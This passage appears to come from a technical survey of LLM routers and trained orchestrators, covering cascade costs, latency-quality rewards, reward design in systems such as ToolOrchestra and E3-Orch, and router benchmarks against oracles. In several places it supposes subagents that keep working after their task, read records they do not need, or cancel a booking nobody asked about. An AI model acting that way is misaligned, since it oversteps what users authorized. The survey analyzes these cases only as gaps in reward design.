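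In one test, models classified headlines about gold by whether they suggested that the price was going up, going down or staying flat, or did not mention the price. FrugalGPT first sent each headline to GPT-J, a cheap model, and accepted the answer if the scorer gave it more than 0.96. Otherwise it sent the headline to J1-L and accepted an answer that scored above 0.37. GPT-4 handled the rest. An optimizer used labelled examples to choose the order of the models and the thresholds. The cascade cost 80 percent less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 percent more accurate, partly because the cheap models got some headlines right that GPT-4 got wrong.

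Chen and colleagues also report savings of up to 98 percent. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that this figure and the smaller ones come from different settings of the same system. The 98 percent figure applies when the cascade only has to match the best single model's accuracy.

A cascade can also cost more than always using the strong model, because it pays for the cheap model even when it rejects the answer. If the cheap model costs *k*, the strong one costs *K*, and the cascade accepts a share *a* of the cheap model's answers, the average cost is k + (1 − a)K, which is less than *K* only if *a* is greater than k/K. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the strong one, the cascade saves money when it accepts more than 10 percent of the cheap model's answers. At 60 percent, it costs half as much as using the strong model alone.

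Newer cascades still test the answer, but in other ways. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes AutoMix, in which a model checks its own answer, and Agreement-Based Cascading, which checks whether several models agree. Neither confidence nor agreement is the same as correctness, since a model can be confident in a wrong answer and several models can share a mistake. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) mentions other recent methods that learn a separate confidence signal to decide when to escalate.

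An exception is the cascade in *BudgetMLAgent* (2024), a system of agents that automates machine-learning tasks. It switches to a more expensive model for a step if the cheap one repeatedly fails to produce the required format or chooses an action it has already taken a set number of times in a row. The second condition concerns how an agent works, and it can take work away from an agent that is stuck in a loop.

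The rule tests for repeated actions, not whether the agent's goal is bounded. An agent that finishes its task and then starts ten others would never trigger it as long as it kept doing different things, while an agent with a bounded goal might trigger it by repeatedly running the same failing test.

### Learning while the router is in use

The routers described so far mostly learn from data collected beforehand. A *bandit* router learns from its own choices. It finds out how well the chosen model did but not how the others would have done, just as a gambler who plays one slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", learns only what that machine pays. The router must therefore divide its choices between models that have done well and models it knows little about.

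A router's measure of success depends on the feedback it gets. Yan and colleagues mention MixLLM, a bandit algorithm that balances quality, cost and delay and adjusts to user feedback. *IPR* (2025) describes PickLLM, which learns from a reward that combines the same three quantities.

*Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (Chu, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) addresses a problem that delay causes for such rewards. After an agent has decided to use a type of tool, such as web search, the router chooses which company's version to call. The same method can choose between language models that do the same job.

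A common reward for speed and quality is α*u* − (1 − α)*t*, where *u* is the quality of the answer and *t* is the delay, both between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, a provider that answers instantly with a quality of only 0.1 scores 0.04. A provider with a quality of 0.65 and the longest possible delay scores −0.34, so the router picks the fast provider even though its answers are nearly useless.

Chu and colleagues divide quality by delay instead. Their score is

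u / (1 + τ / L)

where τ is the delay and *L* is a reference time that the operator chooses, 1.5 seconds in their experiments. Suppose the better provider takes exactly 1.5 seconds and the worse one takes almost no time. The better one now scores 0.65 / 2, or about 0.33, and the worse one scores 0.1. Speed can no longer make up for an answer with hardly any value.

The router adds a bonus for providers whose quality is uncertain, so that it tries them occasionally. It reduces this bonus if another provider already looks better for that kind of query. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, scores the quality of each answer from 0 to 1, taking 64 milliseconds on average. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, the new score improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. The improvement was much smaller for ordinary web search, where the two best providers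 were almost equally good.

Dividing by delay makes a slow candidate less attractive without ruling it out. *RouterWise* (2026) sets a target for delay and adjusts the penalty until the system meets it. *ConsRoute* (2026) uses a more general formula in which utility rises with answer quality and falls with delay and cost. It is designed to preserve the quality of always using the strongest model while sending suitable queries to cheaper ones.

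These latency terms could penalize an agent that keeps working after finishing its task, but only if the router measures the time until the agent stops. If the agent returns its answer and then continues in the background, its response time doesn't include the extra work.

### When a choice of agents is worth having

All these methods assume that it is worth choosing between candidates at all. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, give a formal condition. They divide tasks into kinds, such as high school mathematics and college mathematics, and estimate how often each agent is correct on each kind. The *appropriateness* of orchestration is then

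C_max / C_rand

where C_max is the accuracy of a selector that always picks the best agent for the kind of task, and C_rand is the accuracy of picking agents at random. If all the agents are equally good at everything, the ratio is 1 and there is nothing to gain. Their theorem links the ratio to how much the agents differ. It shows that, for any ratio above 1, there are problems in which careful selection beats random selection by at least that much. It doesn't show that this happens in every group of agents that differ.

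A ratio above 1 also doesn't mean a team needs several agents. Suppose two kinds of task are equally common, and one agent is right 90 percent of the time on the first and 50 percent on the second, while the reverse is true of the other agent. The best selector is right 90 percent of the time and a random one 70 percent, which gives a ratio of about 1.29. Now suppose one agent is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds and the other 50 percent on both. The ratio is again about 1.29, but the team could use the better agent for everything.

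To include cost, Bhatt and colleagues multiply an agent's accuracy on the current kind of task by its average accuracy on all kinds, then divide by its price. In the earlier example, if each model's accuracy is the same on every kind of task, A scores 0.81 / 0.8, or about 1.0, and B scores 0.49 / 0.1, or 4.9. B wins easily, and the formula has no λ that a user could adjust to give accuracy more weight.

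They call an agent redundant if another has the same accuracy on every kind of task. By this definition, an agent that stops when the job is done and one that never stops are interchangeable if they are right equally often. Their framework can account for other considerations by using yes-or-no rules to exclude agents before it compares scores. Their example is a rule that only a human may handle high-risk decisions. A rule about bounded goals could take the same form, but they don't propose one.

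### Ten objectives compared

The table below compares ten objectives. They come from well-known early routers, a few other papers on choosing models or agents, and a search for routing papers since October 2025 about latency, cost or quality. The sample therefore contains more latency terms than a random selection of routers would. The search did not cover terms about behaviour or safety, so a term missing from the table may exist elsewhere. A later section covers safety and permission rules.

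Nine of the ten objectives in the table score a candidate only on its answer, cost or speed. The exception is BudgetMLAgent, which has a rule about repeated actions. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that real applications would also have to consider latency, fairness, privacy and environmental impact. Of these four, only latency has its own term in the later objectives. It is also the easiest to measure, since a router only has to time the response.

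| Objective | Success signal | Cost term | Latency term | Constraints | Behaviour beyond the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrugalGPT, Chen and colleagues | Correct answer, as estimated by a trained scorer | Price of tokens and requests | None | Average cost within a budget | None |
| Hybrid LLM, Ding and colleagues | Small model's BARTScore close to the large model's | Share of queries sent to the small model | None | Adjustable quality threshold | None |
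| RouteLLM, Ong and colleagues | Human votes, GPT-4's verdicts and answer keys | Share of queries sent to the strong model | None | Adjustable threshold α | None |
| *BudgetMLAgent* | Response in the required format | Cheapest model first | None | Limit on retries | Repeated actions trigger a switch |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Correct answer | Accuracy divided by price | None in the score | Yes-or-no rules, which can exclude slow agents | None, though a rule could add one |
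| *LLMRank* | Accuracy or another task-specific score | Dollars per query, times λ | None | None | None |
| ZeroRouter, Yan and colleagues | Predicted correctness | Estimated price, subtracted | Estimated delay, subtracted | Optional caps on cost and delay, and a minimum accuracy | None |
| *ConsRoute* | Answer quality, with the strongest model as the standard | Lowers utility | Lowers utility | None | None |
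| *RouterWise* | Quality score | None | Penalty adjusted to meet a target | Latency target and feasible system set-ups | None |
| Chu and colleagues | Score from a small language model | None | Quality divided by a delay term | None | None |

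## What orchestrators learn when they are trained to delegate

A router usually applies a formula its designers wrote. When developers train an orchestrator, they write only a reward, and the orchestrator learns from it which subagents to call, what to ask them and when to stop. The reward is good evidence of what the orchestrator selects for, but its training tasks also affect what it learns.

Orchestrators are usually trained with *reinforcement learning*. The orchestrator attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Training changes only the orchestrator. Its subagents are finished models, and the developer can reach many of them only through another company's paid service. Training can't fix a subagent that works badly, but it can teach the orchestrator to call that subagent less often or to give it clearer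 instructions.

Most of the reinforcement learning in this section uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives each attempt an *advantage*,

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

where *R* is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from a group of attempts at the same task. Training makes an attempt's choices more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because the comparison is only with other attempts at the same task, a correct answer can count against the choices that led to it if the other attempts scored higher.

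### ToolOrchestra's reward

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained an orchestrator because models without this training delegated in lopsided ways, which a later section covers. They started from Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and is much smaller than most of the models it learned to direct. In each of up to 50 turns, the orchestrator reasons in text, calls a tool and reads the result. Its tools include web search, a search of local documents, a code interpreter, specialist models for mathematics and programming, and general models such as GPT-5.

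The orchestrator receives a short description of each model. To write one, Su and colleagues ran the model on ten training tasks and had another language model summarize the records. The description of Qwen3-32B lists mathematics and biology as strengths, and chemistry and occasional mistakes in function calls as weaknesses. This published example covers only skills, although the summarizing model had the full record of each task and could also have mentioned habits, such as carrying on after the answer was found.

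After each attempt, a program records whether the attempt solved the task, how much money it cost, how long it took and how many times it called each tool. It then rescales each of these quantities within the batch of attempts:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Cost and time are made negative before rescaling, so the cheapest attempt gets 1 for cost and the most expensive gets 0. If all the attempts tie on a quantity, they all get 0 for it. A *preference vector* holds the user's weights, from 0 to 1, for success, cost, time and each tool. The reward for a successful attempt is the weighted sum of the rescaled quantities, and the reward for a failed attempt is 0.

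Suppose a user gives success a weight of 1, cost 0.5 and time 0.2, and has no preference among tools. Four attempts at one task might score as follows.

| Attempt | Answer | Cost | Time | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 5 cents | 4 minutes | 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.7 |
| B | Right | 10 cents | 9 minutes | 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.475 |
| C | Right | 25 cents | 14 minutes | 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 1 |
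| D | Wrong | 15 cents | 6 minutes | 0 |

The average reward is about 1.04, so attempt C has a slightly negative advantage. Training makes its choices a little less likely, even though they led to the right answer.

If attempt D had also been right, success would not have affected the rewards, because all four attempts would have tied on it. Attempt A would then have earned 0.7 and attempt C zero. So once the orchestrator can reliably solve a kind of task, it learns only to solve it more cheaply and quickly, or with the tools the user prefers. If all four attempts had failed, they would all have earned zero and the orchestrator would have learned nothing from them.

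These weights can favor a cheap, fast method over a much more reliable one. In batches with mixed results, a method that is always the cheapest and fastest earns 1.7 when it works, while one that is always the most expensive and slowest earns 1. Even if the slow method never fails, the fast one earns more on average as long as it succeeds more than about 59 percent of the time (1 / 1.7). A user who cares mostly about accuracy would need much lower weights on cost and time.

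### What counted as a solved task

The effect of this reward depends on what counts as success. For questions with a short answer, such as a name or a date, GPT-5 compared the orchestrator's answer with the correct one. That test does not measure anything the subagents did along the way.

Su and colleagues also built ToolScale, a set of about 4,000 artificial tasks in ten areas such as travel, medicine and finance. Each task comes with a database, functions for reading and changing it, and a list of correct function calls. An attempt succeeds if it leaves the database in the same state as the correct calls would, works on all the required entries, and mentions the information the task requires.

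The database check can penalize overreach. Suppose a customer asks to move one booking, and the system also cancels a second booking that looks like a duplicate. The final database no longer matches, so the attempt earns zero. But the check catches only lasting changes to the database. A system that read every customer's record before moving the booking would still succeed, and would lose only the money and time spent on the extra reading.

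### What ToolOrchestra's training changed

In November 2025, Su and colleagues reported that their orchestrator scored 37.1 percent on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. GPT-5 with basic tools such as search and a code interpreter scored 35.1 percent. The orchestrator also cost an average of 9.2 US cents and took 8.2 minutes per question across that exam and FRAMES, a test whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 cost 30.2 cents and took 19.8 minutes.

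This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the orchestrator could call other models and GPT-5 could not. A fairer baseline is the untrained Qwen3-8B with the same tools and models. It scored 30.6 percent on the exam at an average cost of 27.6 cents. Training therefore added 6.5 percentage points and cut the cost by two thirds.

Much of the saving probably came from calling GPT-5 less. The untrained model called it 6.0 times per task on average, and the trained model called it 1.6 times. Calls to the cheaper GPT-5-mini rose from 0.5 to 1.7, and local searches from 0.8 to 1.8. This is direct evidence of a reward moving work from GPT-5 to other candidates because of its price, since GPT-5 itself had not become any worse.

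Su and colleagues then replaced the models in the pool with ones that the orchestrator had not been trained with, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and Codestral. It scored 22.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, while the best of six untrained orchestrators with the same pool scored 17.8 percent. It was also the cheapest of the seven, at 34.8 cents. Its score and cost were both much worse than with the original pool, which included GPT-5, but its lead over the other orchestrators suggests that it had learned to use descriptions of models, and not just a fixed list of preferred ones. It also performed well when the original models were given new prices, scoring 36.9 percent at 7.5 cents.

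### Asking for private tools

The preference vector lets a user's wishes about tools affect the reward. Su and colleagues created training examples by having one language model write instructions with corresponding vectors and another check that each vector matched its instruction. They added the instruction to the task, so the orchestrator had to learn to act on preferences written in ordinary sentences.

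In one example, an employee has confidential information on a company server that can run open models. The employee asks the system to avoid outside services as much as possible. The matching vector gives a weight of 1 to local search and to two open models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama-3.3-70B. Web search and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini get 0, as do accuracy, cost and time.

This vector rewards the use of private tools but doesn't penalize the use of outside ones. Suppose a batch has two successful attempts that differ only in their use of local search and o3. In the first, the orchestrator searches local documents ten times and sends one question to o3. In the second, it searches five times and doesn't use o3. The first attempt scores 1 and the second scores 0, although the second is what the employee asked for. The vector also rewards extra local searches even when they are useless, because cost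 and time have no weight.

A negative weight on o3 would fix this, but the weights can't go below zero. A user who must keep data away from o3 would do better to remove it from the pool, which turns the preference into an eligibility rule. The orchestrator should still work without o3, because Su and colleagues trained it with a random subset of the tools for each task.

The orchestrator scored 46.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, 68.4 on FRAMES and 79.5 on τ²-Bench, a test of customer service with tools. The questions came with preference instructions attached. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models not trained to delegate, scored 40.2, 63.4 and 73.5. The scores are calculated with a variant of the orchestrator's training reward, which gives zero for a wrong answer and otherwise a weighted sum of tool use, success, cost and time. They don't measure how often each system followed the instructions,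 and they favour the orchestrator because it was trained on nearly the same formula.

A user could express a preference for bounded goals in the same way. If the pool contained two copies of a coding agent, one of them instructed to stop when the tests pass, the user could give that copy a weight of 1. The orchestrator would learn to favour it by name, without the system having to measure whether an agent's goals are bounded.

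### Training on success alone

Sakana AI, the Japanese company that sells Fugu (see the section on deployed routers), published two designs in December 2025 that have no cost term. One of them, *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At each turn, a small coordinator picks one of seven models and gives it one of three roles. A thinker plans, a worker does part of the task, and a verifier accepts the current answer or asks for a revision. The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer or the coordinator reaches its turn limit, normally five.

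The coordinator has 0.6 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000 of them. They used an *evolution strategy* instead of ordinary reinforcement learning. It tests a few dozen slightly altered versions of those parameters on tasks, then averages the versions, giving more weight to the better ones, to get the next starting point. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the coordinator trained this way scored 61.5 percent when each answer had a strict length limit. With REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method, it scored 25.3 percent after a comparable amount of testing and kept dividing the work almost evenly among the seven models.

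Without the length limit, TRINITY scored 86.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, against 83.8 percent for GPT-5 alone. Its coordinator had learned to favour the strongest models, and for this benchmark it used only GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It gave no programming work to the four open models, even though they were cheaper, because the reward didn't include price. On four benchmarks it had not trained on, TRINITY beat every individual model on three and tied with Claude Sonnet 4 on the fourth.

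*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator with more freedom. The Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes a whole workflow in advance, including which earlier results each model can read. For a programming problem, it might ask one model to devise an algorithm and another to turn it into code. It earns a reward of 0 if a program can't parse the workflow, 0.5 if the workflow runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right.

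The Conductor scored 83.9 percent on LiveCodeBench and 87.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best single models in its pool scored 82.9 and 84.8 percent. A version with 3 billion parameters learned to pick the same models in the same proportions but did worse. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the gap to the better instructions the larger version gave those models, so performance depended on the instructions as well as the choice of models.

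The Conductor used about three steps on average, though it could have used up to five and its reward didn't penalize extra steps. It used about two for multiple-choice questions and three or four for programming. So training on success alone doesn't always produce the longest possible workflow, perhaps because an extra step can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. But the number of steps is a crude measure of work, since one step can be a very long answer from an expensive model.

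Nielsen and colleagues later trained the Conductor further, with a random subset of the models available for each question. When only open models were available, it outscored Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10 percent in a test with limits on answer length. Before this training, it had rarely used open models. A user who wants only private tools can therefore restrict the pool and still get good results, without the loophole in ToolOrchestra's preference vector.

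### What a cost reward adds

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares the same orchestrator with and without a cost term, which neither Sakana paper does. It describes commercial systems that coordinate agents during a task, such as Claude Code's agent teams and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm, but argues that most orchestration still relies on hand-written rules and prompts. The paper's orchestrator, E3-Orch, sets a milestone (an intermediate goal), plans the subtasks for it, gives them to subagents and uses the results to set the next milestone.

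In a long task, it is hard to tell which decision caused a success. Liu and colleagues therefore rerun the task from the same point with different decisions, which produces a tree of attempts. They score each milestone or plan by the results of the branches below it, with separate rewards for performance, cost and completeness.

The performance reward accounts for the amount of evidence. If a decision led to *k* successes in *n* attempts, the reward is the probability that its true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in *n* attempts, assuming beforehand that all success rates are equally likely. One success in one attempt gives a reward of about 0.83, four successes in four attempts give more than 0.99, and four failures in four attempts give 0.5.

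The cost reward compares a decision with the alternatives tried at the same point:

(average cost of the alternatives − cost of this decision) / standard deviation of the costs

where the average and standard deviation cover the whole set, including the decision itself. A decision earns a positive reward if the work that follows it is cheaper than average. Unlike in ToolOrchestra, it earns this even if the work fails, so the performance reward has to outweigh the appeal of cheap failures.

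The completeness reward is 1 if the orchestrator's output is well formed and can be carried out, and 0 otherwise. For example, a plan must name subagents that exist, and its subtasks must not have circular dependencies. Despite its name, the reward mostly checks the orchestrator's own plan, not whether the subagents finished their work and stopped. A subagent affects it only if its work produces no result for the milestone.

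Liu and colleagues tested E3-Orch on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, simulated household tasks, online shopping and research questions. They ran every test with two sets of subagents, one based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the other on GPT-5-mini. E3-Orch scored highest every time, by 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points. When tokens from expensive models counted for more, it also achieved 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per token as the best competing system.

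When E3-Orch was trained without the cost reward, its scores fell by only 0.7 to 1.7 points, but its subagents' token use, weighted by price, rose by 82 percent on mathematics, 73 percent on the household and shopping tasks and 24 percent on research questions. An orchestrator rewarded only for success and well-formed plans therefore had its subagents do a lot of extra work that didn't improve its results. A subagent that keeps working after it has finished its task would be at little disadvantage with such an orchestrator.

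That doesn't mean the cost reward taught E3-Orch to prefer subagents that stop on their own. Token use can also fall because the orchestrator makes fewer calls, sets smaller subtasks or picks cheaper models. The subagents all worked in the same loop of reasoning and tool use, and the orchestrator saw them as two anonymous profiles that differed in capability and cost.

During training, the cheaper subagent's share of the calls rose from 59 to 75 percent on a mathematics benchmark and from 62 to 77 percent on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. On the household tasks, it fell from 55 to 32 percent. The cost reward therefore made the orchestrator use the expensive subagent where the difference in skill was worth the price, instead of sending everything to the cheapest one.

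Liu and colleagues designed the profiles so that a developer can add more information about each subagent. When they added another attribute describing capability, E3-Orch's scores improved. A developer could also add a line on whether a subagent stops when its task is done. The orchestrator would learn to use that line only if stopping affected one of the three rewards, most likely cost.

### Writing the subagent's goal

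The orchestrator in *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) creates a new subagent for each subtask, whereas those discussed so far choose among existing ones. It separately chooses each subagent's instruction, context (the information the subagent starts with), tools and model. The orchestrator can only delegate or finish, and it delegates at most ten times. Each subagent can take up to 50 steps.

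This design makes boundedness partly the orchestrator's decision. The instruction states the subagent's objective and what counts as success, so the orchestrator can write a bounded task, such as "find the year the bridge opened and report it", or an open-ended one, such as "find out everything you can about the bridge". It can also impose an external limit by withholding tools that the subtask doesn't need. The orchestrator might not need to look for candidates with bounded goals, because it could give any candidate a bounded task. However, the candidate might not treat the task as bounded.

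Ruan and colleagues state the objective as success minus λ times cost, where cost may include money, tokens, tool calls or time. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 2,000 examples of orchestration by Gemini 3 Flash. They did not use reinforcement learning to optimize the objective directly. With Gemini 3 Flash as the subagent, the trained orchestrator's accuracy on GAIA rose from 57.0 to 68.5 percent, but the average cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68. It made 56 percent more attempts than before training, because it had learned from the examples to keep trying and imitation did not reward it for lowering cost.

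In a second experiment, the researchers improved the orchestrator's prompt without changing its weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of earlier attempts, including their accuracy and cost, and proposed changes to the prompt. After each of five rounds, the researchers kept the prompt that best balanced accuracy and cost. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 72.1 to 75.2 percent, and the cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The cost fell only in this experiment, where it was part of the feedback, but the two experiments used different orchestrators and pools, so they are not a controlled comparison.

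AOrchestra achieved its best result without training. With Gemini 3 Flash as both orchestrator and subagent, it solved 80.0 percent of GAIA's tasks, while OpenHands, the best competing system, solved 66.1 percent with the same model. Choosing which context to give subagents seems to have helped. On a sample of 50 GAIA tasks, accuracy was 96 percent when the orchestrator chose the context, 86 percent when it passed on only the instruction, and 84 percent when it passed on all the context.

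### Whether any reward scores a subagent's conduct

A subagent's conduct is how it worked, as distinct from the answer it returned. A reward for conduct could penalize a subagent for reading files it didn't need or for continuing to work after it had finished the task.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *JT-SAFE-V2*, seem a likely place to find one. They describe a language model designed for safety and a system called Safe-MoMA, short for "Safe Mixture of Models and Agents", which decides whether to give a task to a single model, a single agent or a team of agents. Its orchestrator learns from the reward

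R = R_task − λ_c C − λ_l L

where *C* is the cost of computation, *L* is the delay, and each λ is a weight. For a single model or agent, *R_task* depends only on whether the task succeeded. For a team, it also includes a bonus for each subtask completed. Despite the system's name, the formula has no term for safety.

Feng and colleagues do reward safety when they train the JT-Safe-V2 model itself. A stronger model checks its answers against a list of risks, and violations lower the reward. But that training can protect Safe-MoMA only when JT-Safe-V2 does the task. Feng and colleagues' list of preferred models for different tasks includes DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2-5-Thinking, all from other developers. The orchestrator is not rewarded for choosing whichever of these behaves most safely. Feng and colleagues say that Safe-MoMA costs over 30 percent less than always using the largest model,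 and elsewhere in the paper they put the saving at 42 percent.

The subtask bonus comes closer than the other rewards to measuring each subagent's work separately, but it depends on whether the subagents completed that work. It could also encourage the orchestrator to create more subtasks than a job needs. If each completed subtask adds 0.1, a team that splits a job into five parts earns 0.3 more than one that splits it into two. The orchestrator would learn to add unnecessary subtasks unless the extra expense and delay reduced the reward by at least that much, or Feng and colleagues scale the bonus in some way that the formula doesn't show.

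None of the six systems in this section has a separate reward term for a subagent's conduct. TRINITY's verifier checks whether the answer so far is correct, complete and relevant, but it affects the coordinator's reward only through the final result. ToolScale's database check can fail a whole attempt because of an unwanted action, but it doesn't identify the subagent responsible. Six systems are a small sample, and other developers may have added such a term.

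Adding a penalty for changes outside the request to ToolOrchestra would be technically simple. Its reward already includes the number of calls to each tool, so a designer could also count the files that subagents changed outside the request and enter that count as a negative number, like cost. Deciding which changes the request covered would be harder, because repairing one function sometimes requires edits to several others. The count would also measure only what a subagent did, not whether its goal was bounded.

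## How well routers predict which model will succeed

A router with poor estimates of each model's chance of success can pick the wrong model even when it applies its formula correctly. Researchers measure the resulting loss in accuracy against an *oracle router*, a hypothetical router with advance information about which models will answer each query correctly. The oracle fails only on queries that no model in the pool answers correctly.

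### Twenty-one routers on the same data

Researchers who introduce a new router usually choose their own models and questions to test it on, which makes results hard to compare across papers. Lu and colleagues gave all 21 of their methods the same training and test questions on each of five benchmarks. When cost was ignored, the top five methods differed by 0.22 percentage points on average, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. On the RouterBench benchmark, the top 15 methods were within 0.23 points of each other.

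Nearest-neighbour matching, which relies on similar past queries, did about as well as any other method. It averaged 76.95 percent across the five benchmarks, and the best method, Zooter, averaged 77.01. Nearest-neighbour matching came first or second on four benchmarks and third on the other, 0.02 points behind the leaders. Some methods did much worse, including Hybrid LLM, the older design for choosing between a small model and a large one, which averaged 66.1 percent.

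The best router scored roughly 10 to 30 points below an oracle that chooses models perfectly, depending on the benchmark. On Nine-by-30k, a nine-model benchmark that Lu and colleagues built, the best router answered 68.4 percent of queries correctly and the oracle 82.7 percent. The oracle beat the best single model by 11 to 37 points across the benchmarks, so the routers seem to have achieved only a small part of the possible gain over using one model.

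The top methods also nearly tied when the score took cost into account. Across four values of λ, the weight on cost, the top five methods on Nine-by-30k differed in utility by an average of 0.18 points on a 100-point scale.

### Average ability and individual queries

Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn how good each model is overall and little about which model suits a particular query. Suppose model A answers 75 percent of queries correctly and model B answers 70 percent. If the router's estimates of the chance of a correct answer range from 0.73 to 0.78 for A and from 0.67 to 0.72 for B, the router sends every query to A, including those that only B can answer.

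The main evidence comes from hard queries, defined as those that few models answer correctly (three or fewer in a pool of nine). On Nine-by-30k, routers scored 66 points below the oracle on hard queries and 7 points below it on easy ones. Across the five benchmarks, hard queries made up 9 to 43 percent of all queries but accounted for 53 to 81 percent of the gap. The routers chose nearly the same mix of models for hard queries as for queries in general, strongly favoring the model that was best overall, even though the correct answers to hard queries came from many different models.

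Routers can also disagree often and still be about equally accurate. Some pairs chose different models for as many as 70 percent of queries, but the accuracy of two routers typically differed by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. In most disagreements, both chosen models were right or both were wrong. In the rest, each router chose the correct model about as often as the other.

The preference for strong models can become extreme. According to Lu and colleagues, Lai and Ye found in *When Routing Collapses* (2026) that trained routers tend to choose the same few models. As the example of models A and B helps explain, the router always picks the model with the highest estimate, so a small but steady lead can bring one model all of the work. Lai and Ye's own router, EquiRouter, was among the top five in the comparison but didn't rise above the plateau.

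To test whether more training data would help routers make finer distinctions, Lu and colleagues collected answers from the same nine models to about 300,000 training queries, up from 23,000. They also used a larger *encoder*, the model that turns a query's text into numbers, and trained it together with the router instead of leaving it fixed. These changes improved eight routers by an average of 1.24 points (range 0.31 to 2.13), but the routers were still about 13 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router that used the larger dataset and encoder, but left the encoder fixed, matched their average accuracy of 69.4 percent.

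When tested separately, the larger dataset, the larger encoder and the extra training each added less than half a point. The dataset and the extra training together added 1.19 points, and the larger encoder then added only 0.05 more. A bigger encoder is therefore unlikely to be all the routers needed, though these results don't rule out gains from a very different kind of training data.

All these routers chose a model before any model had attempted the query. Lu and colleagues suggest that better routers may need to see part of an attempt, because a model can run into difficulties that aren't apparent from the question's wording. CodeRescue and other cascades already use this kind of evidence. The text of a query may still contain a better signal than the tested routers found. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that this kind of negative result applies only to the signals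 and learning methods that researchers have tried.

### Routers against the best single model

LLMRouterBench, which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, compares routers with a simpler alternative: sending everything to one model. Li and colleagues call this baseline Best Single. It is the model with the highest average accuracy across all the datasets, and they identify it after seeing the results. For each dataset, they calculate

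Gain = router's accuracy / Best Single's accuracy − 1

Gap = 1 − router's accuracy / oracle's accuracy

and then average each measure over the datasets. If a router scores 60 percent, Best Single 58 and the oracle 80, the gain is about 3.4 percent and the gap is 25 percent. Because these are ratios, a very hard dataset can have a large effect on the average. An improvement from 4 to 6 percent on one dataset counts as a gain of 50 percent.

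In the test with 20 small models, the leading routers again scored similarly. One of them, Avengers, groups similar queries into clusters and needs no neural-network training. The leaders also scored close to a "dataset oracle", which uses the best model for each dataset on every question in it. This suggests to Li and colleagues that much of the routers' gain may come from telling apart broad subjects, such as mathematics and programming. Replacing the encoder made little difference here too.

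The routers did badly on queries that few models could answer. On 410 test queries, about 12 percent of the total, at most three of the 20 models were right. Avengers answered 24.6 percent of these correctly, and EmbedLLM, another leading router, answered 23.2 percent. Choosing a model at random would have succeeded at most 15 percent of the time, so the routers had some useful information. But they could have beaten chance just by favouring models that were strong overall or in the relevant subject.

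In the test with 13 leading models, several routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, failed to beat Best Single on accuracy. They also didn't reliably match its accuracy for less money. These results count against the claim that routing automatically improves on a good default model. They matter less to a customer who doesn't know which model is best, because Best Single is chosen after the results are known. A router that merely matched it would save that customer from having to test all 13 models.

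Li and colleagues also found that adding more models to a pool brought diminishing returns, and that a carefully chosen subset could do substantially better. The choice of pool may therefore affect the results more than the design of the router.

Scores on RouterArena, a public platform from 2025 for comparing complete routing systems, are hard to interpret. According to Li and colleagues, the platform reports each system's overall performance, not how every model did on every question, and the systems use different models. A system that scores higher than another may have a better router or just better models.

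### How much of the oracle gap is real

The oracle gap can overstate how much opportunity a router wastes. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Most benchmarks record one answer per model and give the oracle credit if any of those answers is correct, even if the model that gave it would often get the question wrong.

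*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) shows how luck can inflate that oracle's score. Suppose ten models each have an independent 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly. The oracle succeeds if at least one recorded answer is correct, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A router that has to choose one model in advance will be right only 10 percent of the time, whichever it picks, so the 55-point difference comes entirely from giving the oracle ten chances.

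In general, if the models' chances on a query are p₁, p₂ and so on, the best possible one-model router succeeds with probability

R = max(p₁, p₂, …)

while the usual oracle, if the answers are independent, succeeds with probability

U = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

A router that picks only one model cannot capture the difference, U − R. Chen estimated this difference from 30 answers per question by each of 11 open models. It averaged 0.37 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 3.54 points on the harder MATH-500 and 5.10 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. These figures depend on the assumption that the models succeed independently of one another. If they tended to succeed on the same attempts, the difference could be smaller or zero.

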